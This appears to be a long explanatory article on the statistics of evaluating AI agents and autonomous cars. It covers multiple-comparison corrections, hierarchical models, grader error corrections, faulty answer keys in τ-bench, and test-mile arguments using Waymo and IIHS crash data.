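The required sample size grows slowly with the number of claims. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons between language models requires 2.11 times as many questions as no correction. Of ten pairs whose scores differed by two to five percentage points, four were too close to separate without the correction and six with it.

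### Launching only the categories that passed

A company whose agent passes in seven of its ten categories will be tempted to launch those seven and leave the rest to employees. The intersection-union argument then no longer applies, because a bad category can be launched even if others fail. If the agent's failure rate is 1% in all ten, the chance that at least one category passes all 299 of its tests is 40%, the same as for ten versions of one agent.

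As with the 100 candidate agents, many of the categories that pass can be bad. If nine categories have failure rates of 1% and one has a rate of 0.1%, the company will launch an average of 0.45 bad categories and 0.74 good ones.

The Bonferroni correction also solves this, but a procedure Sture Holm published in 1979 is less strict. Holm's procedure uses each category's p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were 1%.

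1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Launch the first category if its p-value is at most 5%/10, the second if its p-value is at most 5%/9, and so on up to 5%/1.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too high, and launch none of the remaining categories.

To see why this works, suppose m categories miss the limit. When the procedure first launches one of them, at least m categories have not yet been launched, so that category's p-value must be at most 5%/m. By Bonferroni's reasoning, the chance that any of the m categories has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

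Yosef Hochberg's 1988 procedure uses the same levels as Holm's but starts with the largest p-value and works down. At the first p-value that is low enough, that category and all those with smaller p-values can launch. If each of the ten categories has 299 clean tests, all ten can launch under Hochberg's procedure, whereas none can under Holm's because its first comparison requires 528. But the FDA warns that Hochberg's procedure controls the error only under certain conditions, such as when the tests are independent. Holm's controls it however the results are related.

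A weaker standard is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of launched categories that miss the limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × i/10, and selects the i categories with the smallest p-values for launch. Its standard form also requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence.

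Suppose each category gets 528 tests. The p-value is 0.5% with no failures, 3.1% with one and 10% with two.

| Results in the ten categories | Bonferroni | Holm | Hochberg | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clean, one with one failure | 9 launched | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Eight clean, two with one failure | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Five clean, four with one failure, one with two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

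In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) think false discovery rate control makes most sense in fields like genetics, where researchers test thousands of possibilities and expect to find several real effects. It would suit a company choosing which of 500 small categories to study further. It is harder to defend for launches, because if 5% of the launched categories are bad, they could include the one with the largest refunds.

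The company can avoid corrections for multiple tests by deciding in advance what order to test the categories in. It tests each one at the usual 5% level and stops at the first that fails. It can wrongly launch a category only if the first bad one in the order passes, which has at most a 5% chance. This suits a staged release, but an early failure blocks every later category, however good its results.

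### Corrections in studies of language models

When an evaluation is far too small, a better correction for multiple comparisons barely improves its power to detect a real difference. In Arawjo's simulations of small evaluations with pass-or-fail results, that power was 12.0% with Bonferroni, 13.4% with Holm and 13.5% with Hochberg.

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looked for demographic combinations that change a language model's answers, using data with some planted effects. With one regression method, the Holm correction flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct.

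*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) selects evaluation rules that meet an error tolerance. After six rules had passed, Holm's procedure accepted another that Bonferroni excluded. The paper notes that passing Holm's procedure is only a decision and does not supply an error bound for that rule. A refund company that uses the procedure to launch a category therefore can't publish that category's ordinary 95% bound as if no selection had taken place.

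*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested whether gates at the point where an agent commits to an action changed its behavior on τ²-bench. The paper used two measures for each of four combinations of domain and model, and no effect was significant after Holm's correction for these eight tests. It compared results task by task, so three repetitions of a task did not count as three independent cases.

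*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a method for choosing between deployment rules, such as how many attempts an agent gets before a person takes over. The method limits the chance of choosing a rule under which released answers are wrong more often than permitted, so its guarantee covers the choice of rule as well as the test.

### Reducing the burden

If every category must pass, the company can choose among several plans that require fewer test runs or allow more failures. The last column is for an agent that fails 0.1% of the time in every category.

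| Plan | Total tests | Chance of passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories, no failures allowed | 2,990 | 5% |
| Ten categories, one failure allowed in each | 4,730 | 42% |
| Ten categories, two failures allowed in each | 6,280 | 77% |
| Ten categories, three failures allowed in each | 7,730 | 92% |
| Ten categories, a sequential test in each | about 4,400 on average | at least 95% |
| Three broader categories, no failures allowed | 897 | 41% |
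| Three limits of 1% and seven of 5%, no failures allowed | 1,310 | 27% |

The plans that allow failures use the earlier totals of 473, 628 and 773 tests in each category.

The sequential plan uses Wald's test to compare failure rates of 0.1% and 1%, with a 0.5% risk of false rejection in each category. A category with a true failure rate of 0.1% needs about 440 runs on average, by Wald's formula. Testing can end as soon as any category fails, and a category still undecided when the budget runs out counts as failed. Bhardwaj's software instead sends inconclusive results to a person, which may be sensible, but the 5% limit does not cover that person's approvals.

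Merging categories assumes that their failure rates are similar. If two equally common categories share a 1% limit, the agent can fail almost 2% of the tasks in one as long as it never fails in the other. The company should decide which categories to merge before seeing results, or it could merge a failing category with a good one so that the average passes.

Setting looser limits for rare categories assumes that their failures do no more damage than other failures. A category that makes up 1% of requests and has a 5% limit can add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and 59 tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. But that limit would be too loose if the category consisted of $10,000 refunds, because it would allow one in 20 of them to fail.

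### Borrowing strength between categories

Hierarchical models use the results from all categories to estimate the failure rate in each. They assume that the rates come from a common distribution, so a category with few tests borrows information from the rest. If that distribution is Beta(a, b), the estimate after x failures in n tests is

(a + x) / (a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the common rate a/(a + b) and the category's own rate x/n. The common rate has the same weight as a + b tests.

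Suppose nine categories each have one failure in 500 tests, while split payments have one failure in only 50. A full model would estimate from the data how similar the categories are. To keep the example simple, assume the result is Beta(1, 499), a distribution that has an average of 0.2% and carries as much weight as 500 tests.

| Split payments | Judged alone | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 2% | 0.36% |
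| 95% upper limit | 9.1% | 0.86% |
| Chance of approval if the true rate is 1% | 0% | 91% |
| Chance of approval if the true rate is 3% | 0% | 56% |

The estimate for split payments meets the 1% limit only because it borrows from other categories' results. Judged on its own results, the category could not pass with 50 tests even if none failed. More tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. With 500 tests of split payments and the same common distribution, the category would almost never pass if its true failure rate were 3%, but it would still pass 44% of the time if the rate were exactly 1%.

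Medical researchers have measured this effect in simulations of basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated five groups of 13 patients. They set each method to approve the drug for a given group 10% of the time when it worked in none of them. When the drug worked in several groups, a standard hierarchical model approved it for groups where it didn't work up to 42% of the time.

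They also reanalyzed a real trial in which none of ten colorectal cancer patients responded. Analyzed separately, this group had a 0.8% probability of a response rate above 15%, the level that counted as inactive. When the analysis borrowed information from the other groups, the probability was 26%.

Gelman and colleagues favor hierarchical models, arguing that separate analyses ignore relevant information. They say that correcting for multiple tests by widening the intervals leaves poor estimates unchanged, while a hierarchical model improves the estimates by moving them closer together. They simulated experiments on coaching in eight schools where the true effects differed little. With separate analyses, 7% of the differences between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign.

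This defense is strongest for comparisons between categories. Pulling estimates together makes it harder to claim that split payments are worse than ordinary returns, so false claims of a difference become rarer. But when the other categories have low failure rates, it also makes it easier to claim that split payments fail less than 1% of the time. An approver needs protection against making that claim when it is false.

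Borrowing information across groups can still produce more correct decisions overall. When Daniells and colleagues drew the true response rates at random, the hierarchical model gave the correct decision for all five groups 63% of the time, compared with 58% for separate analyses. But it also led to approval of at least one ineffective group about twice as often (11.7% against 5.7%).

Newer models can estimate an unusual group separately from the others. Daniells and colleagues' strictest version borrows information only between groups with identical observed response rates. With equal group sizes, it kept false approvals at or below 11.2% in their main scenarios, but when the drug worked in every group, it raised average power only from 88.0% to 89.8%. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng, 2026) extends this kind of model to a drug's benefits and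 side effects together, and allows a group to be unusual in only one of them.

Evaluations of AI use hierarchical models too. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to make the estimate more stable for a task with 200 questions when other tasks have 10,000 or more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without sharing information across five tasks, and chose the hierarchical model, which shares it, because it predicted held-out results better.

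The company should approve the agent to handle split payments based on tests of split payments, which it made a separate category because it suspected that they were different. Predictions that are accurate on average are a weaker basis for approval, though they are reasonable for describing results or deciding which category to test next. Employees can handle split payments until enough tests have been run.

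## Mistakes by the grader

All the calculations so far assume the grader correctly identifies which runs failed. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can flag more successful runs than failed ones.

Suppose the refund agent fails 0.5% of the time, and the grader flags 1% of good runs as failures and misses 10% of bad ones. In 10,000 runs, the grader flags 45 of the 50 failures and about 100 of the 9,950 good runs. The reported failure rate is therefore 1.4%, almost three times the true rate, and the agent seems to miss its 1% target.

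| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of flagged runs that were good |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |

The same grader is adequate for an agent that fails 20% of the time, but when an agent fails 0.1% of the time, nearly all the failures the grader reports are grading mistakes.

### Correcting the reported rate

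Let f be the share of runs the grader flags, a the share of failures it catches, and b the share of good runs it flags by mistake. Then

f = a·p + b·(1 − p)

and solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (f − b) / (a − b)

For the refund agent, the corrected failure rate is (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests that a language model grades.

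The company doesn't know a and b, so it must estimate them from runs that people have checked. Suppose people confirm that 500 runs were good, and the grader flagged five of them. The 95% Wilson interval for b is 0.4% to 2.3%. At the lower end, the corrected failure rate is 1.1%. If b is above 1.445%, the corrected rate is negative, which researchers usually report as zero. The company therefore can't tell whether the agent meets its target, no matter how many runs the grader has marked.

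*Noisy but Valid* builds this uncertainty into an approval test. For a target t, the limit on the flag rate becomes L = b + (a − b)t, which is 1.89% here. The test then lowers the limit by a safety margin, 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence. The square of the standard error is

L(1 − L)/n + t² · a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − t)² · b(1 − b)/m₀

where n is the number of automatically graded runs, m₁ the number of known failures and m₀ the number of known good runs. With a 1% target, t² is 0.0001 and (1 − t)² is 0.98, so uncertainty about false flags matters far more than uncertainty about misses. With 10,000 graded runs, 50 known failures and 500 known good runs, the company could approve the agent only if the grader flagged less than 1.13% of its runs. An agent that never failed would have a flag rate of 1%. Checking 5,000 good runs would raise the limit to 1.56%, but a company that can check so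 many by hand could test the agent without an automatic grader.

Small samples can make the correction produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items were in a catalog. For one catalog, people had labeled only three items as missing, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unstable when a and b are close together, because it divides by their difference. It adds that testers can reuse a grader's error rates for another model only if the grader makes mistakes equally often on both models.

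### Failures the grader misses

People can remove false flags by reviewing every flagged run, but this doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. Missed failures make a zero-failure test too easy to pass.

If the grader catches 70% of failures, an agent that fails 1% of the time produces a visible failure in only 0.7% of runs. A clean test then needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.7 × 0.01) = 426.5

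or 427 runs in place of 299. If the company ran only 299, an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass 12% of the time.

The company also has to show that the grader catches at least 70% of failures. It can do this by choosing one of these plans in advance, giving the grader known failures, and counting the misses.

| Misses allowed | Known failures needed, 95% confidence | Chance that a grader that catches 90% passes |
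|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 39% |
| 1 | 14 | 58% |
| 2 | 19 | 71% |
| 3 | 24 | 79% |

As when every category must pass, requiring both tests keeps the risk of false approval at or below 5%.

The known failures have to resemble the real ones. With a failure rate of 0.5%, people would have to read about 2,800 random runs to find 14. Testers can create failures with less work, for example by changing the amount of a refund in the records, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. Testers can't use failures that the grader found, since it caught all of those.

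### How accurate model graders are

Graders' measured accuracy varies widely. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here, because when a check flags nothing, the corrected failure rate is zero or less, whatever the true rate.

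The language model had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a fault with the cart or the order confirmation. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, personalization and brand voice, and the model marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final check didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A company should therefore measure the errors of its whole grading process, including how it uses the model's verdicts.

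Other studies measured both kinds of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault for failures on 50 airline tasks.

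| What the grader had to find | Found | Flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in coffee orders | 0 of 23 | not measured |
| Similar review comments | 61 of 70 (87%) | 3 of 94 (3%) |
| Faulty tasks, GPT-5 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Faulty tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 of 25 (96%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Newer models may do better, but even the 3% in the second row is too high for measuring a failure rate below 1% without human review. That 3% comes from only 94 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.0%.

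A grader can also give a nearly correct average while making many individual mistakes. In the catalog study, the model made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so its overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

People miss failures too. Two people independently read 80 of the coffee conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in nine, and eight of these conversations were the same. Of the eight conversations they disagreed on, seven had a real defect that one of them had missed.

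### Combining automatic grades with human checks

Prediction-powered inference combines automatic grades for many runs with a small random sample that people also check. Let F be the grader's failure rate on the large set, f its rate on the sample, and h the rate that people find on the sample. The estimate is

p̂ = h + λ(F − f)

where λ controls how much the automatic grades count. Suppose the grader flags 145 of 10,000 runs. People check another 1,000 and find five failures, while the grader flags 14. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.5% + 1.45% − 1.4%, or 0.55%.

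According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, but the choice of λ affects its precision. With the refund agent's error rates, using the human checks alone gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. Giving the automatic grades full weight (λ = 1) raises it to 0.34, while the best λ, about 0.28, lowers it to 0.19.

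*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human checks needed falls by about R², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones. For the refund agent, that is a 28% reduction. The reduction would be 83% if the agent failed 20% of the time, or 90% if the agent kept its original failure rate but the grader never flagged a good run as a failure.

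Treating automatic verdicts as correct can be badly misleading. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, the interval based on this assumption excluded the true value. But the method requires people to check a random sample of cases. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions assume earlier results don't influence which cases people check. Intervals based on the normal approximation are also unreliable when the sample contains only about five failures, so the method is better suited to estimating a failure rate than to approving an agent.

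### Faulty answer keys in τ-bench

A program that compares an agent's result with an answer key makes mistakes when the key is wrong. Princeton's tracker lists grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline test, a count that comes from a review by Amazon researchers in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025). In one task, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wants to do neither, yet the key requires a $150 certificate. An agent that follows the policy fails this task on every run and could pass only by issuing the certificate against the policy.

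Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited airline scores to about 70%. GPT-5 averaged 45.3% on the original tasks and 78.9% on their corrected version.

An impossible task contributes nothing to pass^k, the average chance that all k runs of a task succeed, so it lowers the maximum score for every k. Ambiguous tasks make an agent look inconsistent. Suppose an agent that makes no mistakes faces 26 sound tasks, 15 impossible ones and nine ambiguous ones that it passes half the time, depending on how the simulated customer behaves. Its average success rate is 61% and its pass^5 is 53%.

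Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Leaving these tasks out raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of the rise may come from removing hard tasks, since the researchers started their search with tasks that agents almost never passed, although they then checked each one by hand. The agents also had real problems with reliability, since their average was still only 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

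Rabanser and colleagues found that leaving out the faulty tasks made agents' confidence in their own answers look much more accurate, because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent seem overconfident. Consistency scores did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that fails an impossible task every time counts as consistent.

Careful reviewers can disagree about which tasks are faulty. The Amazon and Princeton-led reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both flagged as faulty. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the benchmark's developer, Sierra, changed 29 tasks in its 2026 revision but did not change the policy.

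Even a low rate of faulty answer keys can make a perfect agent likely to fail a zero-failure test. If 1% of keys wrongly reject correct behavior, the agent has a 95% chance of at least one reported failure in 299 cases.

### When nobody can check the answer

Sometimes people can't supply the right verdict either. If an agent changes a website to keep visitors interested, only a noisy experiment can indicate whether the change worked. Prediction-powered inference doesn't work in such cases because it needs at least a few correct labels. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, November 2026) presents a method that is designed for them.

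For each decision, the method collects evidence that it was right and evidence that it was wrong, in the form of e-values. It then tests every possible list of right and wrong decisions with a bet against that list. For 90% confidence, it rules out a list if the bet has turned $1 into at least $10. The remaining lists give a range for the share of decisions that were right, and this range holds even if the decisions depended on one another or the testers stopped early.

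The researchers had Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each propose up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a software library for analyzing networks. They timed each change on randomly generated networks. When a change had to save at least 5% of the running time to count as correct, the estimated lower bound on the share of correct changes was about 15% for Opus, and the upper bound for Haiku was 11%. These bounds are valid on average and are not confidence limits. The researchers present the comparison as a case study.

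The refund company could use this method to learn whether changes to its messages reduce complaints. It is less useful for individual refunds. Repeated measurements can't show whether a decision followed the policy, so people have to read the case.

### What to check first

1. Review every flagged failure. Kirgis and colleagues' procedure asks whether the agent broke the written policy, whether it did what the customer asked, and whether the answer key conflicts with the policy, the database or a reasonable reading of the request. The failure is the benchmark's fault only if the agent acted correctly.
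2. Review a random sample of passes. Checking only failures can only lower the measured failure rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a test of questions about documents by reviewing answers that had scored zero. This found errors efficiently but left the test's overall error rate unknown.
3. Hide the automatic verdict from the reviewers. The catalog study showed it to them, and acknowledges that this pulls people's judgments toward it.
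4. After correcting an answer key, grade all runs of that case again, including the ones that passed.

Suppose the refund company reviews all 145 flagged runs and confirms 45 failures, then checks 1,000 random runs that the grader passed and finds no failures. If it allows a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the upper bounds are 0.60% for failures the grader catches and 0.37% for those it misses. The total of 0.97% is just below the target. One failure among the 1,000 passed runs would raise it to about 1.2%. Reviewing 1,145 random runs instead would take as much work, but the company would find only about six failures for its developers to study, rather than 45.

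## Very rare failures and the test-mile argument

The refund company can show a failure rate below 1% with a few hundred accurately graded tests. Some failures have to be far rarer, such as an agent emptying a company's bank account or a driverless car killing someone. Showing a rate one thousandth as high takes a thousand times as many tests, and for low enough rates, nobody can run enough before release. The best-known calculation of this kind concerns cars.

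### Three questions about test miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Each mile counts as one test, and a death counts as a failure.

They first asked how many miles without a death would show that the cars' death rate is no higher than the benchmark. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence level, the answer is the zero-failure formula:

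n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles, which matches the result from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Since some deaths are likely even with good cars, they next asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within a fraction δ of its true value. If x deaths occur, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% takes 96 deaths. At an expected death rate of λ per mile, the distance is

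n = (1.96/δ)² / λ

or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The third question was how many miles would show that the cars are safer than people. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' lower one. For 95% confidence and 80% power,

n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, this comes to 11 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces it to 5 billion, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time.

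| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving 11 billion miles would take the fleet about 500 years, and about 99 people would die during the test. The mileage estimate is slightly too low because the formula, like the Wald interval, bases its margin of error on the observed count. An exact test needs about 13 billion miles. The human death rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

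Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release cannot by itself show whether autonomous vehicles are safe enough, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended developing other methods, running pilot studies, and writing regulations that change as evidence comes in.

The answer to the third question depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, an exact test could allow up to two deaths in 578 million miles, and the cars would pass it 87% of the time. That distance is about a twentieth of 11 billion miles, but the fleet would still need 26 years to drive it.

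### The argument about software in 1993

Two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, had already made this argument about software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machines. Showing that such software fails catastrophically no more than once per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

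Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a record without failures gives little assurance about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year.

One proposed solution was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, two would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that confirming this independence at such low failure rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

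### Adding what engineers already know

A car developer knows more than its test miles show. It has inspected the design, tested the parts and perhaps added a simple backup system that stops the car when the main software fails. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take this knowledge into account.

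An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, but in the conservative method the assessor states only a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on that rate that no car could beat. Many prior distributions fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion.

If no deaths occur, the least favorable prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit p that the company wants to prove. The probability that the car meets the limit after n clean miles is then

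θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Setting this to 95% gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

In one of the paper's examples, the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

Deaths change the comparison, as the method's formula shows when applied to the same limit.

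| Deaths during testing | Ordinary 95% bound | Conservative method, 90% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 275 million miles | 69 million |
| One | 435 million | 1.6 billion |

The increase is so large because one death nearly rules out an almost perfect car. In the least favorable case, all the prior confidence that the car meets the goal was confidence that it was almost perfect.

The saving in the first row comes from the prior. The assessor was already 90% sure before the car had driven a mile, and the test only has to raise that to 95%. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time. The argument therefore relies less on the road test and more on the evidence behind the 90%. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019),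 suggests that verified backup systems could supply part of this evidence, but calls justifying sufficiently strong prior beliefs an unsolved problem.

### Simulations, staged scenarios and minor events

According to Zhao and colleagues, by 2020 Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Driving 10 billion real miles without a death would put an upper bound of 0.03 per 100 million miles on the death rate. The same result in simulation would bound the rate only in the simulated world. For example, if the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that blinds the car's cameras, more simulated miles won't reveal the problem.

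Scenario tests put a system directly into dangerous situations, so testers don't have to wait for them to occur. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids some common human mistakes, but it provides little evidence about mistakes that people seldom make, because those are missing from a collection of human crashes.

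One such mistake occurred in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not approved to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and the car stopped in a traffic lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

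Testers can also count minor events, which are frequent enough to measure. For test cars, they usually count disengagements, in which control passes from the software to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to 528 disengagements over 51 months of Waymo's tests, and estimated that the median distance to the next disengagement had reached 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety. Fewer disengagements could mean that drivers trust the software too much and intervene too late. A company judged on its disengagement count also has a reason to discourage interventions. A trend from past versions cannot show whether the latest update made the car more dangerous.

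### What Waymo's miles have shown

Driverless cars have since covered far more miles in public service than they did in testing. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

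| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag opening | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, computed as if the human rate were known, so they leave out any error in the comparison.

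That error could be larger than the sampling error, which makes outside studies valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

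The advantage varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The two analyses also use different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS used police reports from the whole urban area. The choice of benchmark therefore greatly changes the estimated benefit. It doesn't reverse the result, since Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is less than half the 1.49 that the IIHS found for human drivers across the cities it studied.

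Teoh and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective. The study excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a careful person. IIHS's president says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Quartz (2026) reports a similar objection from analysts, that the cars use only city roads mapped in advance.

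Crash rates also leave out some harms. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists blocked traffic, hindered emergency services and test drivers hurt by sudden braking. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its car, as police data do for human drivers, so it would omit the truck that fell from the freeway.

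A weaker objection, from Streetsblog NYC (2026), relies on city totals, which can hardly show whether Waymo's cars are safe. The article points out that San Francisco's streets have not become safer. The city recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and deaths rose from 26 to 27. But Waymo drove only about 0.02% of the miles in the areas and years that the IIHS studied, and even if its share in San Francisco is now many times higher, its cars would barely affect these totals.

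### Whether fewer people die

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 collision in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. According to Boing Boing (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

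There may have been a third fatal crash. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not including any that its comparison leaves out, such as crashes on freeways or those still awaiting a police report.

Waymo's record counts each fatal crash that involves one of its cars, so the RAND benchmark, which counts deaths across all traffic, isn't the right comparison. The IIHS data are a closer match. In the areas studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six. The chance of two or fewer would be 6%, and the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is therefore not yet distinguishable from that of human drivers at 95% confidence. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

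The uncertainty could soon shrink. The upper bound would fall to the human rate at about 286 million miles if the full count is two, or at about 352 million if it is three. Waymo drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. Analysts who recalculate the bound every month would need a method that allows repeated checks.

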